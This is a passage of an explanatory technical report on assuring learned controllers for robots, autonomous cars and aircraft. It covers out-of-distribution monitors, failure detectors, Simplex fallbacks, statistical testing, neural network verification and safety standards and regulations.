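For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Engineers could require three alarms in a row, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a false alarm on one frame will probably recur on the next. False alarms would therefore probably be more frequent than the one set of three images in 8,000 expected if errors were independent. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response, which matters if the unfamiliar object is close. It may be better to use the alarm for a mild response, such as slowing slightly, where frequent false alarms are tolerable.

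### Unfamiliar and dangerous are different properties

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". A car can pass an advertisement with a strange design, or a field of unusual crops, without changing how it drives. A familiar input can also lead to a bad decision, as may have happened when passing vehicles hid a police officer from a Waymo car.

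The right response also depends on the kind of unfamiliarity, which a single alarm does not identify. Hodge and colleagues compare a blurred road sign with a sign of a new type. The car may only need to get closer to read the blurred sign, but a clearer view won't reveal what the new sign means.

### When wrong predictions look familiar

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, found a case in which the learned model keeps the monitor from detecting danger. Many robots plan with a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed command. A monitor can compare the predicted state with states from the training data and reject the command if the predicted state is unfamiliar.

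The researchers trained such a model to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle, using only drives without collisions. The data contained many positions near the obstacle but only safe steering commands in those positions, so the model learned that steering made little difference there. When the researchers gave it a command that would cause a crash, it predicted almost the same next state as for a safe command. That state resembled the training data, so the monitor accepted it.

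A simple bound describes the failure. Suppose that changing the command by an amount $d$ changes the true next state by at least $m\,d$ and the predicted one by at most $L\,d$, where $L$ is smaller than $m$. If the prediction for the original command was off by $\varepsilon_0$, the new error is at least

$$(m-L)\,d - \varepsilon_0$$

With $m=1$, $L=0.1$, $\varepsilon_0=0.05$ and $d=1$, the prediction moves by at most 0.1 and is wrong by at least 0.85, so a monitor that uses only the predicted state has little change to detect.

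In the experiment, the average nearest-neighbour score stayed below the alarm threshold however far the researchers moved the command from the safe one. Disagreement among the models sometimes decreased as the commands became less familiar, because they all shared the same fault. A third score, which uses a generative model to estimate how typical a prediction is, responded more but still missed some dangerous commands.

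Yu and colleagues changed the training to penalise the model for ignoring commands in well-covered states. They then let a random controller propose commands and used each monitor to reject unfamiliar ones.

| Monitor | Safe simulated runs, ordinary model | Safe simulated runs, changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 80% |
| Generative score | 91% | 96% |
| Disagreement among models | 38% | 44% |

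On a real robot trained on an hour of collision-free driving, the success rate rose from 24% to 38% with the nearest-neighbour monitor and from 90% to 100% with the generative score, in 50 trials each. The new training makes the model respond to commands but does not guarantee correct responses. It also does not address unfamiliar camera images, which caused trouble in the real trials.

The choice of training data created this blind spot by leaving out collisions, which would have shown the effect of a bad command. Excluding them is an obvious rule for a curator who wants good driving, and collecting them on purpose may be dangerous.

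### Failure detectors for robots

A robot's monitor can watch for failure directly, whether or not the inputs are unfamiliar. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines such a monitor as a score $s$ of everything the robot has observed and done so far, $\tau_t$. The detection time is the first moment at which the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}$$

Lowering $\delta$ triggers earlier alarms on failed runs but also more alarms on runs that would have succeeded. A detector could classify every run correctly and still have no practical use if it raised the alarm only after the failure, such as after a cup had hit the floor.

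Sentinel, a detector that Agia describes in his Stanford thesis, uses separate checks for two kinds of failure. Policies that use action chunking often predict more actions than they carry out, so consecutive predictions overlap. Sentinel compares the overlapping parts, and if they keep disagreeing, the policy is probably behaving erratically. The second check is for robots that move smoothly but do the wrong thing, as when the simulated arm fetched soup instead of tomato sauce. It uses a vision-language model to assess from camera images whether the task is progressing. Neither check needs recordings of failures.

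*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses failures as well as successes for training. One network estimates the risk in the current scene, and another predicts how a proposed action would change it, so the system can give a warning before the robot moves. However, the robot may encounter a new kind of failure that the training data did not include. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a detector that needs only camera images and the written task, so engineers can attach it to a robot without access to the policy. The detector learns first from unlabelled recordings and then from a smaller set labelled for failure and completion.

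Combining several signals does not always help. In one test, Or ran monitors on 700 unaltered recordings of a robot pushing an object and on 5,250 recordings with artificial changes to the positions or commands. The error between the predicted and recorded positions had an AUROC of 98%, compared with 83% for disagreement among the five models. A combined alarm, which took the largest of three scaled scores, reached 96%, which was worse than prediction error alone. The test favoured prediction error, because each change altered either the positions or the commands but not both. As Or warns, the absence of an alarm does not certify that a movement is safe.

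### Planning with a margin for error

A controller can also keep operating outside its training data if it leaves a large enough margin for its own errors. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) combines this idea with model predictive control, in which a program uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again.

One method checks a learned dynamics model against held-out examples and uses conformal prediction to bound the model's error at each planned state. Examples closer to that state get more weight, $\rho^{D}$ at distance $D$, where $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The planner then surrounds its planned path with a tube that should contain the real path, and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles. A larger error bound widens the tube, so the vehicle passes obstacles at a greater distance.

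For one planned state, the bound holds with probability at least

$$1 - \alpha - \sum_i \tilde{w}_i\, d_i$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chosen failure rate, $\tilde{w}_i$ is the scaled weight of example $i$, and $d_i$ measures how much the probabilities would change if that example swapped places with the new state. The sum is how much the guarantee weakens outside the training data. To limit it, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that the model's errors change gradually from state to state and that the calibration examples are independent of the new one. The first assumption would be less plausible at the sharp edge of a patch of ice. The researchers acknowledge that the second may fail when the controller adds its own recent measurements to the calibration set.

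The method also needs nearby examples to give a finite error bound, so it gives none far from any data. The experiments allowed a failure rate of 10% over 15 steps, or 1 in 150 per step. At that rate, a finite bound requires nearby examples whose unscaled weights add up to at least 149, where an example at the same state counts as one. The probabilities of failure add up as the program replans, so the guaranteed level of safety falls to zero after 150 replanning steps, although the vehicle may still be quite safe in practice.

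In ten simulated runs, a car had to cross a region absent from the training data in which steering and acceleration behaved differently. Ordinary predictive control failed twice, a version with the same margin in every direction failed once, and the full method never failed. With a simulated quadcopter, the full method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and ordinary predictive control in 4 of 10. With so few runs, chance could explain these differences. In another test, the margin was least reliable just after the car entered the new region, when its first prediction errors fell outside the bound. Later errors returned inside it as the car collected data.

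### The Simplex design

Simplex is a standard way to connect a monitor to a fallback. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), it has an advanced controller that engineers cannot fully verify, a simpler backup controller that they can verify, and a monitor that can switch between them. The backup doesn't have to do the task well. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, it rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

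The system must switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the car covers another 2 metres before the next check. The backup must take over when the clear road ahead shrinks to 42 metres, whatever the learned controller proposes. The monitor can apply this rule without determining whether the camera image is familiar.

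It depends on correct measurements and a correct model of the car. On ice that allows only 1 m/s² of braking, the car needs 200 metres to stop, so switching at 42 metres is far too late. The sensors must also detect the obstacle. If detection relies on a learned network, an unfamiliar object can cause both the learned controller and the monitor to fail.

In the original design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add a rule for returning control to the learned policy and retrain that policy during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to verify the backup in advance. Before the advanced controller takes each step, the system checks that the backup would have a safe plan from the resulting state. If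 not, the system carries out the last plan that passed the check. In their case study with F-16 aircraft, this method prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The safety proof relies on a sound prediction of where each plan leads.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a safety analysis of plans to flight-test such a system. A neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another, while the run-time system prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. A safety pilot watches and can take over at any time. The plan limits flights to daylight and to scenarios that the team has prepared and simulated. In some tests, a scripted controller replaces the network so that the team can deliberately approach the limits and see whether the protection works. The paper contains no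 flight results.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using Simplex to control the risk that remains after design and testing. That risk is hardest to control where no simple backup exists.

### When no safe action exists

Stopping is a good fallback for a robot arm or a slow delivery robot, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane to avoid a crash may cause one. Waymo's cars blocked junctions and an ambulance when they stopped during the power cut.

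The best response to an alarm depends partly on how often alarms are false. Suppose that 0.2% of alarms are correct, that carrying on after a correct alarm leads to a crash 10% of the time, and that stopping on a motorway leads to a crash 0.1% of the time. Always carrying on would then lead to a crash after 0.02% of alarms, a fifth of the rate for always stopping. If stopping were ten times safer, it would be the better choice. Engineers therefore need to estimate how dangerous a fallback is in each place the car might use it. A car may need several fallbacks, such as slowing down, leaving at the next exit or stopping on the shoulder.

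Another approach is to avoid states in which the monitor would reject every available command. Yu and colleagues trained a safety filter to do this for a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. With the threshold set to accept 90% of familiar inputs, the arm failed in 4.7% of 1,000 trials and left the task unfinished in 5.3%. A stricter threshold of 80% left the failure rate almost unchanged at 4.6% but raised the share of unfinished trials to 15.7%. Leaving the task unfinished is harmless with blocks, but a car that never completes its turn across a junction obstructs other traffic.

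Hodge and colleagues also describe systems that use large pretrained models to choose or create a fallback during operation. One, called FORTRESS, proposes places where a robot could safely go and plans a route that avoids known kinds of failure. This could provide a response to a situation that engineers had not specifically planned for. But the pretrained model may also be wrong about an unfamiliar scene, and the list of failures to avoid doesn't include those nobody has seen.

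## What reliability can be claimed from tests, proofs and standards

### Tests without a failure

A run of tests without a failure puts an upper limit on how often a system fails. Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, so it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Any failure rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely can be ruled out with 95% confidence. The highest remaining rate satisfies

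$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure show that the rate is below about 0.3%, and a million show that it is below about three in a million.

Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written at the research organisation RAND. They used the 2013 rates for American drivers and assumed 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph. The table applies their formula to three of those rates.

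| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without any such event | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. One death during the test would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles. If the death rate equals the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

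Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling self-driving cars, developers could not show by test driving alone that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles by themselves. In 2025, Waymo's fleet was adding about two million miles a week, and at that pace it would cover the 275 million miles needed in roughly two and a half years. A large fleet can now cover that distance, but only if the company puts the cars into service first.

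### The same conditions and the same software

An engineer on a mailing list calculated that 100 cars could match the human crash rate with 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the miles count only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human driving. Even a test that meets this requirement leaves rare conditions poorly tested. Suppose 1% of driving is in snow, and a fleet drives 275 million miles in the usual mix of weather without a death. Only 2.75 million of those miles are in snow, so we can conclude only that the fleet's death rate in snow is below about 109 per 100 million miles, which is 100 times the human average for all weather.

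The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's August 2025 update introduced a fault around school buses, so miles driven before it were poor evidence about the updated cars. A company that updates its software every few weeks would have to restart the count each time, or argue that the update could not have changed the behaviour tested in the earlier miles.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, calls this assumption "invariance of everything". The writer still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under the most favourable assumption is certainly too optimistic. Since no company would put a car on the road knowing only its mileage, the post also recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that engineers already had.

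For example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a car fails once in a billion miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 10 million. The better car would complete 30 million miles without a failure 97% of the time, and the worse one 5% of the time. Driving that distance without a failure therefore raises the engineers' confidence from 90% to 99.4%. If they had started at 50%, it would rise to 95%. Their final confidence still depends on the evidence behind the starting figure.

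### Approving a landing controller

Jiang and Yang (2026) use this kind of reasoning in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* to decide when to approve a controller. They trained policies to land an aircraft-like vehicle in a simplified two-dimensional simulator and required them to land safely at least 95% of the time. A landing counted as safe only if the vehicle's position, speed and angle at touchdown were all within set limits.

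Before the tests, the method treats every success rate $p$ from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $S$ safe landings and $F$ unsafe ones, the probability that the controller meets the requirement is

$$q = P(p \ge 0.95 \mid S, F)$$

where $p$ now follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+F$. The method approves the controller once $q$ reaches 95%, rejects it once $q$ falls to 5%, and otherwise continues, with at least 30 and at most 100 landings. The table shows four controllers, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and SAC.

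| Controller | Reported success rate | Probability that it meets the requirement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million training steps | 89.8% | 1% | Reject |
| PPO, 7 million steps | 94.1% | 24% | Undecided |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 95.7% | 57% | Undecided |
| SAC, 2 million steps | 99.0% | 96% | Approve |

A rule that only compared the success rate with 95% would have approved the third controller, although the evidence only slightly favored it. Under the Bayesian rule, 58 safe landings in a row are enough for approval, close to the 60 required by the rule of three. A single unsafe landing raises the minimum to 92 landings.

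Some of the reported details do not fit the method. A success rate of 95.7% cannot come from 100 landings. The paper also places the SAC controller's approval at the 74th landing, but no sequence of results would first trigger approval there. The probabilities in the table do match 90, 94, 96 and 99 successes out of 100.

The requirement was also very lenient, since it allowed one unsafe landing in 20. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. Showing a rate that low by testing alone would take about 27 million flights without a failure. Jiang and Yang stress that an approval holds only for the mix of winds, starting positions and faults in the simulator.

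### Testing dangerous encounters more often

Accelerated testing reduces the miles needed to estimate a crash rate by making dangerous encounters more common. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once every 10,000 miles, and a self-driving car crashes in 1% of these encounters. It then crashes once per million miles, so observing 100 crashes would take 100 million miles. If a simulator produces a cut-in every 10 miles, 100 crashes take only 100,000 miles. Because the simulated encounters are 1,000 times too frequent, engineers count each crash as one-thousandth of a crash, which gives the true rate of one per million miles.

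The general method is called importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is how often encounter $x$ occurs on real roads and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbf{E}_{q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise.

Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues applied this idea in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the surrounding simulated traffic to choose when to make a dangerous move, keeping only the safety-critical moments in the training data. This avoids the weak learning signal that Liu and Feng describe in their work on rarity. The team then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary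 testing would.

The speed-up applies only to encounters that the simulated traffic can produce. If no simulated truck drops a mattress, $q(x)$ is zero for that event, and it adds nothing to the estimate however often it causes crashes on real roads. The estimate also depends on $p(x)$, which engineers have to take from recordings of real driving. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common as the recordings suggest, the true crash rate from them is twice the estimate. Accelerated testing therefore gives precise crash rates for known kinds of encounter, but engineers still need road data to estimate the probability of meeting an unknown kind.

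### Proving a property for every input

Tests sample the possible inputs, but formal verification can cover all the inputs in a stated region. Engineers specify a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$f_\theta(x) \in Y \quad\text{for every } x \in X$$

It may find a proof, find an input that breaks the property, or run out of time.

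The classic case is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Guy Katz and colleagues verified its networks in 2017 with a program called Reluplex. Each of the 45 small networks has 300 ReLU units. The five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The five outputs score different turning advice, including "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. One property they checked is that a network never gives this advice when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in that region, which no finite number of tests could do.

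A tiny network shows how a verifier works. Let

$$f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,x-0.5)$$

and suppose engineers want to prove that $f(x)$ is never negative for $x$ between 0 and 1. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting these ranges gives an output between −0.5 and 1, which does not settle the question. The verifier therefore splits the region at 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below 0.5, the second unit returns zero and the first is never negative. Above 0.5, the first unit is at least 0.5 and the second is at most 0.5. The output is therefore never negative in either half, which completes the proof.

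Larger networks need many such splits, and each level can double the number of pieces, so thirty levels can produce more than a billion. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days, and some never finished.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current state of these tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verifiers now get 116 seconds for each of 186 ACAS Xu problems. The networks in the competition range from about 100 adjustable weights to 138 million, the size of a well-known image classifier from 2014. Including a network in the competition does not mean a verifier can prove much about it.

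One set of problems shows how difficult proofs are for image networks of moderate size. The networks classify small photographs into ten kinds of object, and researchers trained them specifically to make proofs easier. Each problem is to prove that a network's answer stays correct if each pixel's brightness changes by no more than a fixed amount.

| Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for every allowed change |
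|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of the brightness range | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 3.1% of the brightness range | 57.2% | 35.5% |

For the network in the first row, the verifier reached no answer on 6.6% of images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A wider version of that network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove only 60.3% of its answers and ran out of time on 14.3%. A more accurate network can therefore be harder to verify.

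A proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools. Many verifiers also treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round the results, so the network can behave slightly differently from its proof when an output is very close to the limit.

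The National Academies judge verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" modern perception networks. They also consider it infeasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks used in many current systems.

### Why a snowstorm is hard to write as a region

Even with a faster verifier, someone would still have to define the set of inputs to check. A few inequalities define the region for the ACAS Xu property, because the network's inputs are distance, angle and speed. A camera network receives pixels, and nobody can write inequalities that include every image of a snowstorm and exclude everything else.

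Allowing larger changes to each pixel does not solve this. A white snowflake on a dark coat changes a pixel by almost the full brightness range. If every pixel may change that much, the region also contains pictures in which uniform white hides the pedestrian. No network could identify the pedestrian in those pictures, so even a perfect network would fail to satisfy the property.

Some competition problems describe physical changes instead, but only small ones. In one, a camera inside a room moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The verifier has to show that the network still recognises the same object.

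Another approach is to join the network to a generator, which turns a few numbers into an image. The verifier then checks every setting of those numbers within a range. In one competition problem, the generator slants handwritten digits, and the verifier checks whether a classifier identifies all the slanted versions correctly. The National Academies consider this approach promising for changes such as weather, which simple changes to pixels often cannot describe.

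However, the proof then covers only images the generator can produce. A generator trained on light snowfall might have no setting for snow stuck to the lens, so a proof for every setting would not include that case.

Proofs about controllers have a similar limit. Some problems in the competition combine a control policy with a model of the system it controls, and the task is to determine whether the system stays safe from every starting state in a specified set. A proof of this addresses the feedback problem, because it covers states that the controller reaches through its own mistakes. But these systems have just two to six state variables, and the proof holds only for the model.

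### Training data as a specification

Safety engineering normally begins with a written specification, and engineers check that each component meets it. For a learned component, the National Academies regard the training data as a specification that is always incomplete. The component's safety therefore relies on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should produce a response between theirs. Koopman's two stop signs show how this assumption can fail, because scenes that look much alike can require different actions.

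The National Academies propose using a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, instead of a complete specification. Developers would set an accuracy target for each scenario based on the harm a failure could cause, and collect enough varied data to meet it. A separate team would write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. If several teams independently produce similar requirements, that is some evidence they have not missed much, although people with the same training and experience may overlook the same things.

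Testing each scenario separately prevents a good average from hiding a weak result in a rare scenario, but it requires many tests. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 scenarios and the failure rate in each must be below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, each scenario needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, or 30 million in total. Simulation makes that many tests possible, but the results are then only as reliable as the simulator.

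A catalogue also cannot include scenarios that nobody has thought of. The National Academies therefore want each learned component to have a detector for novel inputs and a continuing process for collecting those inputs and retraining the system. Engineers can test the detector on kinds of object withheld from training, but this assumes that future novel inputs will resemble the withheld ones. The National Academies say that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

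One paper concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and lists ten gaps in research, including the need for tools to specify data, practical ways to prevent shortcuts, and methods to evaluate whole systems in use. Another open question in the paper is whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a training set. The Good-Turing formula estimates the chance of meeting a missing kind, but not how many missing kinds there are or how dangerous they might be.

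### Road-vehicle standards on unknown hazards

Older vehicle safety standards mainly address faults, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers the risk that a system works as designed but encounters conditions it cannot handle. For example, a camera can work normally and still be unable to see through fog.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known to engineers and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting its use. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests so that they can address those too. They cannot show that none remain, so the standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and to monitor the vehicles once they are in use. The rule of three supports this argument by estimating an upper bound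 on how often unknown hazards cause harm, though it cannot identify them.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim about safety with evidence and reasoning. Developers also have to define measurements that would reveal a false assumption in their argument, and keep collecting them while the product is in use. The standard does not set a number of test miles or a passing score.

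A safety case is easier to disprove when it includes a numerical claim and the company counts the events needed to test it. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars stop for school buses at least 99.99% of the time. Two violations in the first 1,000 encounters would be strong evidence against the claim, even if nobody was hurt, because cars that met the target would do this badly less than 1% of the time. The company would then have to correct the software or withdraw the claim. However, developers choose the claims and write the argument themselves, so the reliability of a safety case depends heavily on how critically independent reviewers examine it.

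### European requirements for training data

Aviation engineers traditionally trace each part of a program to a written requirement, which is impossible for the individual weights of a neural network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance, described in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Applicants have to define the operating domain in detail, show that their data are complete and representative with respect to it, keep the test data independent, and provide evidence that the model will perform well on new inputs from that domain.

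As with other claims of coverage, completeness here is judged against the factors and ranges the applicant has listed. The agency acknowledges that applicants may not always be able to explain a learned component well enough, and that some uncertainty will remain. It allows for this with additional measures to limit the risk, such as monitoring the component during flight or restricting what it may control.

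Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also consider the place and setting in which people will use the system, identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, and work out how to address them. The article allows for data sets that may be impossible to complete, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative".

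The duty was due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws cover.

Article 10 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves these to their own safety laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new rules on AI under those laws. A company that sells a learned driving system in Europe must therefore meet the data requirements in vehicle regulations, which may define representative data differently.
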